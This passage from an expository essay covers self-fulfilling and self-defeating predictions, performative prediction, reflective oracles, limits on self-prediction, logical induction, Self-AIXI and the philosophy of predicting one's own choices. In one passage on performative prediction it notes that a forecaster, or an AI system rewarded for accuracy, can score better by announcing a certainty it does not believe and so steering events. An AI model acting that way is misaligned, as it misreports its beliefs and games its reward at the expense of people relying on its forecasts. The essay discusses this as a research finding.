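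A newspaper that doesn't know the formula may find the fixed point by trial and error. Suppose it publishes 60 per cent, measures how people now intend to vote, publishes that figure, and repeats. The results are 56, 57.6 and 57.0 per cent. Each new error is 0.4 times the previous one and in the opposite direction, so the forecasts approach 57.1 per cent.

Using each result as the next forecast fails if people react too strongly. Suppose that near 50 per cent the reaction is $f(p) = 1.25 - 1.5p$, which has a fixed point at 0.5. A newspaper that first publishes 0.52 gets 0.47, then 0.545, then about 0.43, moving further from 0.5 each time. A forecast of 0.5 would still be correct, and a newspaper that knew the formula could publish it straight away.

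Some reactions have several fixed points, meaning that more than one prediction would be correct if announced. If a respected analyst predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. If the analyst predicts that it will survive, they may leave their money there and it may survive. The analyst therefore can't use accuracy to choose between the two predictions. Ismael describes the extreme case, in which somebody asks an oracle what answer it is about to display. Any answer it displays is true, so it could select one for its effects and still be accurate.

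### Contrarians and sudden jumps

The proof fails if the reaction jumps. Scriven pointed out that in elections it may jump at 50 per cent, where the predicted winner changes. Suppose that 55 per cent of voters support a candidate, but that some of her supporters, making up 10 per cent of all voters, will switch to her rival if a forecast gives her half the vote or more. She then gets 55 per cent of the vote if the forecast is below 50 per cent and 45 per cent otherwise, so no forecast is correct. If only 3 per cent of all voters would switch, a forecast of 52 per cent would be correct.

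Scriven also objected that the forecaster in Simon's result succeeds only by knowing two things that the voters don't: how they would vote without a forecast and how they react to one. A contrary voter rich enough to commission the same research could vote to make an exact forecast wrong. Voters who know only that the newspaper has adjusted its figure have no reason to ignore it, because the adjustment already accounts for their reactions.

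The counterpredictive robot is an extreme case of a jump. Suppose the clerk now announces a probability $p$ that the robot will turn right, instead of naming a direction. The robot turns right if $p$ is below one half and left otherwise. Its true chance of turning right therefore jumps from 1 to 0 when $p$ reaches one half, and it never equals $p$, so the clerk is always wrong.

An engineer can make a correct forecast possible by having the robot toss a coin when $p$ is exactly one half, so that the forecast "50 per cent" is true. The engineer could instead remove the jump by making the robot turn right with probability $1 - p$, which again makes one half the fixed point. In both cases the clerk can get the odds right but has only an even chance of guessing the turn.

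Scriven claimed that a contrapredictive person can falsify statistical predictions as easily as definite ones. If the prediction is that they will choose from the first half of a list $r$ per cent of the time, they can do so $100 - r$ per cent of the time. But when $r$ is 50, this strategy makes the prediction true. To defeat every statistical prediction, the person would need a special response to 50 per cent, such as always choosing from the first half, and their behaviour would then change abruptly when $r$ reached 50.

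### Forecasts that change the data behind them

Some machine-learning systems learn from people who respond to the systems' predictions. A navigation app that predicts a traffic jam sends drivers to other roads, and the next version of the app learns from the traffic that results. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of such cases.

They write $\theta$ for the settings of a predictive model and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results when somebody puts the model into use. The developers measure the model's errors with a loss function, then retrain the model on the latest data and release it again. Three numbers determine whether this process is certain to settle down. The first, $\varepsilon$, is how far the data can shift for each unit of change in $\theta$. The second, $\gamma$, is how sharply the loss curves upwards around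 its lowest point. The third, $\beta$, is how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the settings change by one unit. If

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

repeated retraining converges to a single *performatively stable* model, which is the best one for the very data that its own use produces. Each round multiplies the distance from that model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$.

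In the newspaper's case, $\theta$ is the published share $p$. If the loss is half the squared error, both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are 1. The vote shifts by 0.4 for each unit of change in the forecast, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.4. The condition therefore holds, and each error is 0.4 times the previous one, as above. With the stronger reaction, $\varepsilon$ is 1.5 and the condition fails.

A stable model is the best fit to the data it produces, but a different model might produce data that are easier to predict. Suppose that a candidate's chance of winning is $0.2 + 0.6p$ when a forecaster announces a probability $p$, because people like to back a winner. The fixed point is a forecast of 0.5, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster instead announces that the candidate is certain to win, the actual chance rises to 80 per cent and the expected score improves to 0.20. A forecaster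 who cares only about the score should therefore announce certainty, despite believing that the chance is only 80 per cent.

The Brier score normally rewards honest forecasts, but it no longer does so once the forecast affects the outcome. *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that with two possible outcomes and a limit on the forecaster's influence, a score can be designed so that the best-scoring forecast is as close as desired to a fixed point. This is impossible with more than two outcomes. Designers who reward an AI system for accurate forecasts therefore cannot assume that it will try only to describe the future, because it may score better by making events more predictable.

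Brown, Hod and Kalemaj extended the theory in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* to populations whose response depends on their present state as well as on the latest forecast. Suppose voters move only halfway towards the reaction in the newspaper example each week:

$$s_{t+1} = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,(0.8 - 0.4p_t).$$

If support is now 60 per cent and the newspaper keeps publishing the latest figure, support goes to 58, 57.4 and 57.2 per cent over the next three weeks, approaching the same fixed point as before. The correct forecast for next week, however, must satisfy $p = 0.3 + 0.4 - 0.2p$, which gives 58.3 per cent, different from both the current figure and the long-run one. To be right every week, the newspaper has to know how far the voters' reaction has already gone, much as an engineer needs the robot's current travel-time estimates.

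### Agents that predict one another

A newspaper can forecast how people will vote without the voters trying to forecast what the newspaper will do. When two agents try to predict each other, each one's best action depends on what it expects the other to do, and the other can learn from that action.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young examined this situation in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001). Their example is based on matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Foster and Young changed each player's payoffs by small random amounts that the other player does not know. The players then play repeatedly, observe each other's choices, and try to learn what the other will do next.

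Suppose two players each show a coin, and one wants the coins to match while the other wants them to differ. A perfectly rational player shows whichever side has the higher expected payoff, and has a reason to randomise only when the two payoffs are exactly equal. That requires the opponent's chance of showing heads to equal a precise value, close to one half, that depends on the player's secret payoffs. Two players who don't know each other's payoffs will almost never hit these values, so each usually has one best choice. If both had learned to predict well, each would then be almost certain of the other's choice. But they cannot both be making the best response, so one would switch and make the other's prediction wrong.

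Foster and Young proved that in such games no learning rule lets perfectly rational players learn to predict each other, even approximately. For a positive fraction of the time, the probability a player assigns to one of an opponent's actions differs substantially from the true probability. The proof assumes that players always choose the best option, however small its advantage, so it does not rule out people or machines learning to predict an opponent. Foster and Young later showed that players can come close to equilibrium most of the time if they choose slightly less exactly and occasionally test and replace their theories about each other.

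Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano used randomisation to describe a consistent form of mutual prediction in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). An oracle here is an imaginary device that answers questions about computer programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. One can ask it whether a program $M$ will output 1 with a probability greater than $q$. For programs that always finish, its answer is

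$$O(M, q) = \begin{cases} \text{yes} & \text{if } \Pr(M = 1) > q,\\ \text{no} & \text{if } \Pr(M = 1) < q,\\ \text{yes or no at random} & \text{if } \Pr(M = 1) = q. \end{cases}$$

Suppose a program asks an oracle whether the program will output 1 with a probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would always answer yes and the program would always output 0. If it were below one half, the oracle would always answer no and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly one half. The oracle is then allowed to answer at random, and it answers yes or no with equal odds. None of its answers is false, even though the program always does the opposite of what the answer indicates.

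This is the same remedy as the coin toss at the point where the robot's reaction jumps. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one oracle can do this for all programs at once. Their proof uses a relative of Brouwer's theorem that allows a reaction to jump, provided it can take any value in the gap at that point.

Two agents with access to a reflective oracle can each use it to find out which of their own actions is better, given how the other will behave. In ordinary matching pennies, both show heads half the time. Each knows the other's probabilities exactly and cannot do better by changing its own, but neither can predict which side the other will show next.

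No computer program can be a reflective oracle, but in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that a program can approximate one by making guesses that eventually settle on the right probabilities. They also used a reflective oracle to construct a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses of agents who are uncertain which strategy in the set they face. Such an agent can therefore assign some probability to its opponent's actual strategy, even when the opponent is reasoning about the agent in the same way.

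## What a system can compute about its own future

Unlike the mailroom clerk, the delivery robot can read its own travel-time estimates, random seed and program. Suppose its engineers want it to show its next turn on its screen before it leaves the mailroom. It may still fail because it runs out of memory or time, cannot measure something that will affect the turn, or reacts to its own forecast. It helps to consider these obstacles separately, because a proof about one of them is easily mistaken for a proof that no system can predict itself.

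### Popper's predictor

Karl Popper started the modern debate with *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950). As Takács recounts, he imagined a predictor that knows all the laws of nature and can do any calculation, but is itself a physical machine within the system it has to predict. Popper argued that this machine cannot predict its own future states because it interacts with what it predicts. He also gave a logical reason based on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of axioms that is rich enough for arithmetic, and whose proofs a machine can check, leaves some arithmetical truths unprovable. Popper thought a machine's knowledge of itself must have similar gaps, and concluded that even the world of classical physics is indeterministic.

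That conclusion depends on an unusual definition of determinism. *Randomness in Quantum Mechanics* (2016) quotes Popper's later account of "scientific" determinism, which requires that the future of any closed physical system be predictable to any chosen precision, "even from within the system". If prediction from within is impossible, this doctrine is false, but the present may still determine the future. *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) objects that Popper confuses determinism with prediction.

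Takács also adopts Popper's claim that once a system learns of a prediction, it and the predictor form a single system, so the predictor must predict itself. But interaction alone is not enough to make prediction from within fail. A newspaper and its readers also affect each other, and the newspaper can still publish a correct election forecast if it finds the fixed point.

### Storing a description of oneself

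A memory of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible states, and a description that can pick out any one of them needs $n$ bits, so a full description of the robot's memory would fill the memory. If the robot sets aside $m$ bits for anything else, such as the program that uses the description, the remaining $n-m$ bits can distinguish only $2^{n-m}$ states. With 8 bits in total and 3 set aside, the remaining 5 can distinguish only 32 of the 256 states.

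With compression, a finite system can contain a complete description of itself in some states, but not in all of them. If the second half of an 8-bit memory repeats the first half, four bits and the rule "the second half is the same" describe all eight. Only 16 of the 256 possible states have this pattern. No other coding scheme can shorten every state, because there are fewer than 256 bit strings shorter than eight bits.

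Few forecasts need a complete description of the system. To predict its usual turn, the robot only has to compare two travel times, which it can read without copying them. But to simulate its whole program, it needs a copy of its memory, because running the program on the original would be acting instead of forecasting. The engineer can avoid this problem by copying the robot's memory to a larger computer.

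### Measuring a system from inside

In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, Breuer (1995) proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not they are deterministic. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that, in the classical case, this is because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system.

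Suppose the robot has an 8-bit memory and the office lift is on one of two floors. The robot and lift together have 512 possible states, but the robot's records are part of its memory, so at most 256 different records are possible. Some different combined states must therefore leave the robot with the same record.

The robot may still know where the lift is. If one bit of its memory reliably shows the lift's floor, the 256 combined states in which that bit is wrong never occur. But the robot cannot check whether the bit is reliable from its memory alone, because its memory would look the same if the lift were on the other floor. *Undecidable classical properties of observers* makes a similar point about an observer that tries to determine whether its own observation was perfect. A second observer could check the first, but a third would then have to check the second.

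Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026), in *The View from Within*, calculate how much an observer made of particles can learn in a simple deterministic world where each particle has a position and a momentum. The observer can learn about an object by swapping states with it. If the observer's whole state counts as its record, it then has a perfect record of the object's state before the swap. But the object is now in the observer's old state, so unless the observer knew that state, it has learned nothing about the object's current state.

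Gonda and colleagues therefore also consider repeatable measurements, which would give the same result if the observer made them again. What these can reveal depends on what the observer knows about its measuring equipment beforehand:

- If it knows nothing about the equipment's starting state, it can learn nothing.
- If it knows, for example, the positions of the equipment's particles but not their momenta, it can learn at most half of the object's variables, even if its record includes its own complete state.
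- If it knows the starting state completely, it can learn everything about the object, provided it has enough particles to hold the record.

No physical process in this model can reduce uncertainty about the equipment's starting state, so an observer that doesn't already know that state cannot learn it. When only positions count as records, an observer with $2n$ particles can record the full state of an object with up to $n$ particles, but an observer can never record its own full state.

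Breuer's theorem concerns the present, but it also affects forecasts that require the exact present state of everything, including the forecaster. The robot usually needs much less information to forecast its next turn.

### Simulating oneself takes too long

Obtaining its own program is not an obstacle. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, in his recursion theorem, that a program in any general-purpose language can obtain its own complete text and compute with it. An instruction in English can use the same trick:

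> Print the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Print the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."

Anyone who follows this instruction prints the instruction itself. The quoted half supplies the text, and the unquoted half puts it to use.

A program that runs a complete simulation of itself before acting will never act, because the simulated program must also simulate itself first, and so on without end. If the program did act after $T$ steps, simulating those steps one by one would take at least $T$ steps, and reading the result would take at least one more. That would require $T \ge T + 1$, which is impossible.

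The robot could instead simulate only the part of its program that chooses a route. This works, but if that part takes 1,000 steps and there is no faster way to get its result, the forecast will also take at least 1,000 steps, and the robot could have made the decision by then.

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, uses a table to prove that any general method of predicting decision-makers with a time limit must sometimes be slower than they are. The table lists every such "decider" and every yes-or-no question, and counts silence at the deadline as a no. Its top corner might look like this:

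| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |

A contrary decider reverses the diagonal entries, so it answers no, yes, no and so on. It differs from decider 1 on question 1, from decider 2 on question 2, and from every other decider in the table on some question. It is therefore not in the table and cannot always answer within the limit. No method can work out every entry within the limit, because the contrary decider could then use that method and reverse the result in time. The contrary decider's running time grows at most as the square of the limit, so the table can be computed, but not within the limit.

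Lloyd applies the same reasoning to deciders that can simulate any decider, including themselves, and concludes that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself". He also says anyone who wants to know a decision in advance must put in at least as much effort as the decider. This claim goes further than the theorem, as one of his own examples illustrates.

For years, Lloyd and his wife went to lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He studied the menu at length and felt that anything was possible, but he always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew what he would order from his past lunches, without having to simulate his brain, and he could have predicted it the same way.

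A shortcut can also have no practical use. *Laplace's Demon* (2014), a post on a computer science blog, describes a hypothetical predictor that needs $2^{2^{100}} \log T$ steps to forecast $T$ days ahead. The predictor is faster than waiting only when $T$ is so large that no one will ever need the forecast.

### A program that defies its own forecast

A faster computer would help a robot that lacks the time to predict its own behaviour, but not one programmed to forecast its own action and then do the opposite, because its forecast would always be wrong. This robot makes the prediction itself, unlike the robot that reads the clerk's slip, which has to be shown one.

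Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, give an explicit construction. Suppose an algorithm $A(p, i)$ always correctly predicts whether program $p$ will output 0 or 1 on input $i$. A programmer could use it to write a program $R$ that takes the text of a program $p$ and reverses the prediction for $p$ running on its own text:

$$R(p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } A(p,p) = 0,\\ 0 & \text{if } A(p,p) = 1. \end{cases}$$

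When $R$ receives its own text, it outputs 1 if $A$ predicts 0, and 0 if $A$ predicts 1, so no general predictor can be right about $R$. Nayakar and Srikanth conclude that $A$ must run forever in this case. $R$ then also runs forever, because it needs $A$'s prediction to produce an output, and a robot with this program would stay at the junction.

They then argue that free will involves an uncomputable process outside physics, which machines may be unable to simulate. This does not follow, because $R$ is itself an ordinary computer program.

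Like Turing's theorem, the proof rules out a predictor that works for all programs, but a predictor may still work for every program that an office runs. The proof also does not rule out a predictor that gives correct probabilities, as reflective oracles show.

### Wolpert's inference devices

The physicist David Wolpert removed computers from the argument altogether. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, describes anything that observes, predicts, remembers or controls as an *inference device*. Let $U$ be the set of all possible histories of the universe. In a history $u$, $X(u)$ is the device's setup, including the question someone puts to it, and $Y(u)$ is its answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. The device *infers* a quantity $\Gamma$ if, for every possible value $\gamma$, there is a setup $x$ that guarantees a correct answer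 to the question "Is $\Gamma$ equal to $\gamma$?":

$$X(u) = x \;\Rightarrow\; \bigl(Y(u) = 1 \iff \Gamma(u) = \gamma\bigr).$$

This standard is generous because it also counts answers that are right by accident. Even so, every device fails to infer at least one quantity, its own answer. If $\Gamma$ is $Y$ and $\gamma$ is −1, the condition requires $Y$ to be 1 exactly when it is −1. For example, if an engineer asks the robot, "Will your answer to this question be no?", the robot will be wrong whether it answers yes or no.

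Wolpert's theorem shows that a device that must answer yes or no cannot correctly answer a question to which both answers are false. The theorem assumes almost nothing about physics. It holds even in a finite universe without chaos, and for devices more powerful than any computer. Adding helpers does not avoid this limit, because the device and its helpers together are another device. The limit also applies if the device answers after the event, or if its engineers have already given it the correct value, so it is not specific to prediction.

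The robot could still print "I am about to answer yes" on a separate line and then answer yes, because the question was not about that line. A commenter on *Laplace's Demon* says few people would complain about a demon that perfectly predicted the stock market but could not handle paradoxical questions. In the earlier paper *Physical limits of inference* (2007), Wolpert claimed only that his results prove Laplace wrong "in a limited sense".

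His second theorem is that two devices cannot both infer each other's answers if they can be set up independently, meaning that no setup of one prevents any setup of the other. If they could, some setup of Bob's device would guarantee that $Y_{\text{Bob}} = Y_{\text{Alice}}$, and some setup of Alice's would guarantee that $Y_{\text{Alice}} = -Y_{\text{Bob}}$. Because the devices are independent, both setups could be chosen at once, and the two equations would contradict each other. For example, if Bob has to say whether Alice will answer yes, and Alice has to say whether Bob will answer no, at least one of them will be wrong. One device may still be able to infer the other, but in any group of independent devices at most one can infer all the rest.

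### An argument that nobody can predict AI

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue on the Effective Altruism Forum that proving an advanced AI system safe may be impossible because self-prediction is difficult. They hold that deliberation consists of weighing reasons, and that no intelligent system can be certain of the result before it has weighed them. If an algorithm could predict with certainty whether a system will cause harm, a sufficiently intelligent system could run it on itself and know the result of its own deliberation in advance. They take this to be impossible and conclude that no such algorithm can exist.

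The argument requires the system to have access to the predictor. To use it, the system needs the algorithm, a description of its own current state, the inputs it is about to receive, and enough time before it acts. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a safety algorithm must be simpler than the system it checks, and that an intelligent system can use any mechanism sufficiently simpler than itself. But a system that can run the algorithm may still lack the necessary data. Engineers outside the system may have those data, just as a beginner can predict a chess program's moves by running a copy of it.

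They accept that an outsider who knew enough about a person's brain could in principle predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille. If so, an outsider could in principle predict an AI system too, perhaps with a predictor more complex than the system. They worry that such a predictor might itself be intelligent and need checking. That could make it dangerous or expensive to use, but its predictions could still be right.

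Even a system with full access to the predictor need not face a contradiction. Suppose the robot checks its own program and finds that no command in it can send the robot up the stairs. It then knows for certain that it will not choose the stairs, but it still has to choose between the corridor and the loading bay. A contradiction arises only if the system would react to the forecast by making it false. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum defend the assumption that self-prediction is impossible as intuitively plausible, but they do not prove it.

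They also concede that the argument does not cover probabilistic forecasts, since people can be fairly confident, without thinking it over, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. Against such forecasts, they cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 *good regulator theorem*, which they take to mean that a controller must have the same structure as whatever it controls. But a controller can be far simpler than that, as the line-following robot is when it stays on course despite chaotic draughts without containing anything like a copy of the air in the building.

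### Self-forecasts that work

A program can print "I will print 0" and then print 0. Its forecast is always right and requires no simulation, because the programmer wrote the forecast and the action to match.

The robot can do something similar with its random choices. On an ordinary morning, it can display "90 per cent left" after comparing its two travel-time estimates. To name the exact turn, it can make part of the decision early by drawing its next random number in the mailroom. It then displays the resulting turn and uses the same number at the junction.

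A system can also make a forecast true by committing itself to it. If a delivery robot's screen shows "arriving in 6 minutes" and the trip takes only 5, the robot can wait outside the door for the last minute. The forecast will be right every time as long as no trip takes more than 6 minutes, but some deliveries will be slower. Wolpert makes a related point when he rejects the claim that a prediction can never allow for the effects of learning it. Engineers who design adaptive controllers routinely allow for such effects.

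A system can make forecasts that reach indefinitely far ahead by using an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that no step can break. Suppose the robot begins with a full battery, starts a trip only if the charge is at least 30 per cent, never uses more than 10 per cent on a trip, and uses no power between trips. Its charge can never fall below 20 per cent, because every trip starts with at least 30 per cent and uses at most 10.

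The robot can check this by reading a few lines of its own program, without simulating its future trips or predicting which routes it will learn to prefer. As with any invariant, the proof relies on an accurate description of the system, so it would no longer hold if learning could change the 30 per cent rule or if an ageing battery began to lose more than 10 per cent on a trip.

### Probabilities for one's own future beliefs

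A system may also need to predict what it will believe after more computation. Ordinary probability theory is little help because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed *logical induction*, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them.

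Logical induction works like a betting market. A share in a statement pays 1 dollar if the statement is true, and its price is the probability the reasoner assigns to the statement, so a price of 60 cents means 60 per cent. Each day, a separate process proves more theorems, and the reasoner sets new prices. The traders are all the programs that can calculate their orders reasonably quickly from the prices so far. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that achieves this by choosing each day's prices so that the traders' combined orders cannot gain much, whatever turns out to be true.

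The reasoner computes its future prices, so statements about them are mathematical statements and have prices too. Suppose a statement costs 60 cents today, but the reasoner expects it to cost 70 cents on average next month. A trader could buy a share for 60 cents and sell, for 70 cents, a promise to pay whatever the share costs next month. Next month, the trader sells the share, uses the money to keep the promise, and is left with a 10-cent profit. If such gaps kept recurring, the trader could make unlimited profits, so the gaps must shrink towards zero. The reasoner's current credence therefore comes to match the average of what it expects to believe later, though it can still expect to change its mind without knowing in which direction.

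Logical inductors can also price statements about their own prices. Consider the statement "Today's price of this statement is below 50 cents." At 40 cents it would be true and a bargain, so traders would buy it, while at 60 cents it would be false and worthless, so they would sell. If the inductor prices a new version of the statement each day, the prices approach 50 cents. Traders cannot exploit the remaining uncertainty because their orders have to change gradually with the price, so they cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents.

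These guarantees apply in the long run and set no day by which the prices will be good. The algorithm shows that a reasoner can have sensible credences about its own future beliefs without contradiction, but it is far too slow to use, so the robot would need a much faster method.

### Ideal agents that predict themselves

In the theory of ideal agents, the standard model for many years was AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 and which no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and searches all possible sequences of future actions for the best plan. It does not need to predict its own behaviour because it assumes that it will always do whatever is best.

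In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which replaces the search with self-prediction. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes how Self-AIXI keeps a weighted mixture of policies that it might be following, and updates the weights according to how well each policy predicts its actions. Suppose the robot assigns equal weight to two policies, one that turns left 90 per cent of the time and one that turns left 50 per cent of the time. It then predicts a left turn with a probability of 70 per cent. After three left turns in a row, the weights are in the ratio $0.9^3 : 0.5^3$, or about 85 to 15, and the predicted probability of another left turn rises to 84 per cent.

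Self-AIXI then rates each action by the reward it expects from taking that action now and afterwards behaving as it predicts it will. Suppose a robot earns 7 points for turning right. Turning left earns 10 if it later stops at a charger in the corridor and 2 if it does not. AIXI would turn left and plan to stop. If Self-AIXI predicts a 50 per cent chance that it will stop, it values the left turn at 6 and turns right. If it did reach the charger, it would rate stopping higher and stop. Once it has learned this about itself and predicts a 90 per cent chance of stopping, it values the left turn at 9.2 and turns left. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Meulemans and colleagues, points out that the self-model can also learn to predict its own future improvements.

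If the robot in this example always turns right, it never sees what it would do at the charger, so it may never correct its low estimate of how well it would act there. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) reports unjustified assumptions in the original proof that Self-AIXI eventually acts as well as AIXI. It repairs the proof by having the agent occasionally take a random action, and shows that the agent then comes close to the best possible performance in the long run.

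A self-predicting agent must also include its actual policy among those it considers possible. This is difficult because that policy depends on the agent's predictions about all the policies it considers, including the actual one. Reflective oracles offer one solution. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses them to define a version of Self-AIXI that is uncertain of its own strategy even as it selects each move. The paper suggests that human planning is similar, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

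Self-AIXI still treats itself as separate from the world. It models its policy and its environment separately, and what it learns about its policy does not change its model of the environment. Meulemans and colleagues instead have the agent predict its actions and observations together, using a single model of a universe that contains the agent.

The difference matters if the office buys a second robot with the same program. After three left turns of its own, a robot with separate models would still give the other robot a 70 per cent chance of turning left. A robot with a single model can treat its own turns as evidence about the other robot, because both run the same program, and would raise its forecast for the other robot to 84 per cent as well.

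## Predicting a choice while making it

Self-AIXI forecasts its later choices, such as whether it will stop at a charger, to decide which way to turn now. A separate question is whether an agent can also hold a credence about the choice it is currently making. This question would arise even for an agent with unlimited memory and computing time, and it concerns only the agent's own point of view. Nobody in this dispute objects to a waiter thinking it 70 per cent likely that a diner will order the red wine. The disagreement is about whether the diner can think so while she is deciding.

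### What the thesis claims

The slogan for the negative answer is "deliberation crowds out prediction", which Levi (2007) defends in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions. According to the weak thesis, a person who is choosing does not give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1. According to the strong thesis, she does not give them any probabilities at all. Most defenders apply both theses only to the present choice, so a diner choosing a drink now can still have a credence about what she will drink next Tuesday.

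The strong thesis could mean that such credences are impossible, irrational or useless. *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, by Hájek, attacks the claim that they are irrational. Levi complains that Rabinowicz misstates his view, because neither Levi nor the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn holds that a person who has them must be incoherent. On Levi's view, the diner could assign a probability to choosing the red wine, but it would be "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". He argues that if she also used that probability to work out the value of her options or which bets to accept, principles of rational choice could never rule out any option. Anyone who wants those principles to rule options out should therefore not assign such probabilities for that purpose.

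### Betting on one's own action

Theorists who follow the philosopher Frank Ramsey measure a credence by the bets a person will accept. Suppose a bet costs $C$ and pays $S$ if it rains tomorrow. Someone whose credence in rain is $p$ expects to gain $pS - C$, so she should buy the bet if $p$ is above $C/S$ and refuse it if $p$ is below. The ratio at which she is equally willing to buy and to sell is her *betting rate*, and it equals her credence. A bet that costs 10 dollars and pays 15 has the same ratio as one that costs 4 and pays 6, so she should want both or neither.

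Now suppose the diner values the white wine 4 dollars more than the red and is offered these two bets on her ordering red. If she takes the 10-dollar bet and orders red, she makes 5 dollars, which more than makes up for the worse wine. The 4-dollar bet would make her only 2 dollars, so she should refuse it and order white. No single credence explains both answers, because she is responding to the size of the gain instead of the odds. Her taking the larger bet does not show how likely she thought she was to order red, because the bet itself gives her a reason to order it.

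This is Spohn's argument from 1977, with figures from Rabinowicz, who finds a gap in it. The diner should take the larger bet only if she is sure enough that she will then order red. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she will order white out of habit. Compared with refusing the bet and ordering white, she ends up 1 dollar better off if she orders red and 10 dollars worse off if she orders white. On average she loses 10 cents, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so she should refuse. As stated, Spohn's argument works only if she is certain what she would do, and the weak thesis rules out that kind of certainty.

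A more cautious version of the argument doesn't require certainty. If being offered a bet makes the diner more likely to order red, her response can't reveal how likely she thought it was before the offer. Rabinowicz accepts this, but concludes only that bets are the wrong way to measure her credence. In Hájek's example, he is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would probably lie awake worrying about it. It doesn't follow that he has no credence about falling asleep.

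The strength of the betting argument therefore depends on what a credence is. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, point out that Ramsey's theory defines credences by choices among bets, and that a bet on one's present choice just adds a reward to one of the options. The strong thesis is true in that theory. Someone who thinks a credence is a state that bets usually reveal can accept the wine example and still hold that the agent has a credence about the choice.

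Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that would avoid the distortion. The diner agrees to buy or sell a bet on red at a fixed price, without any idea which the other party will demand, so the agreement gives her no reason to favour either wine. Suppose her credence in red is 0.3 and the bet pays 10 dollars. She would expect to lose 1 dollar if made to buy at 4 dollars, or if made to sell at 2 dollars. She would expect no loss either way only at a price of 3 dollars, so a cautious diner would accept that price and reveal her credence. Rabinowicz admits that this is hardly practical, since people usually have some inkling of what the other party will want.

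In Levi's own betting argument, the diner prefers white wine to red and can buy a bet that pays 10 dollars if she orders white. She has four options, because she can order either wine with or without the bet. At any price below 10 dollars, ordering white with the bet is better than ordering white without it, so her betting rate for white is 1. If her credence equals her betting rate, she is certain that she will order white. But Levi holds that an act is not an option for a person who is certain she will not do it. Red was therefore never an option, so the principle of choosing what one prefers had nothing to exclude, and the same would be true of every choice.

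Rabinowicz replies that the diner would pay nearly 10 dollars only for the bet *together with* the white wine. Likewise, a driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be willing to pull out and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he doubts that he will pull out. Levi answers that a person who is deliberating controls the whole combination, which leaves no room for such doubts. His answer fairly describes what the diner would pay, but it means that the price reflects what she controls and not what she expects. Levi agrees that a betting rate obtained this way does not reveal a degree of belief, and says that his argument was always conditional on equating the two.

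Hájek adds that a rational person need not be certain that she will choose rationally. Even if she is certain that she will, she has something to deliberate about only if she does not see at once which option is best. Until she works that out, she can be unsure which one she will take.

### Uses for a credence in one's own options

Spohn also has a simpler argument, without bets, that the probability of the diner's order plays no part in her decision: she orders the wine she likes most, however probable that order is. The philosopher James M. Joyce, one of Levi's main opponents, agrees that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". But a credence about what one will do can be useful without being a reason to do it.

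According to Rabinowicz, predicting a choice while making it can save effort. A diner who thinks it very unlikely that she will order sherry need not read the sherry list. He also asks why she should give up an estimate she had that afternoon, when sitting down to dinner has not weakened the evidence for it.

Another use is in predicting other things. In one of Hájek's examples, he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if he goes to Iraq. Suppose he thinks the chance that she will worry is 80 per cent if he chooses Iraq and 10 per cent if he chooses Italy. If $p$ is his credence that he will choose Iraq, his credence that she will worry is

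$$0.8p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.7p.$$

A credence of 0.45 that she will worry therefore commits him to $p = 0.5$. If he is not allowed a value for $p$, he is not allowed a credence about his wife's worrying, or about anything else he thinks depends on his choice. Levi accepts consequences of this kind. For example, in Newcomb's problem a reliable predictor has already forecast the agent's choice and filled some boxes accordingly, and Levi concludes that this is not a proper decision problem.

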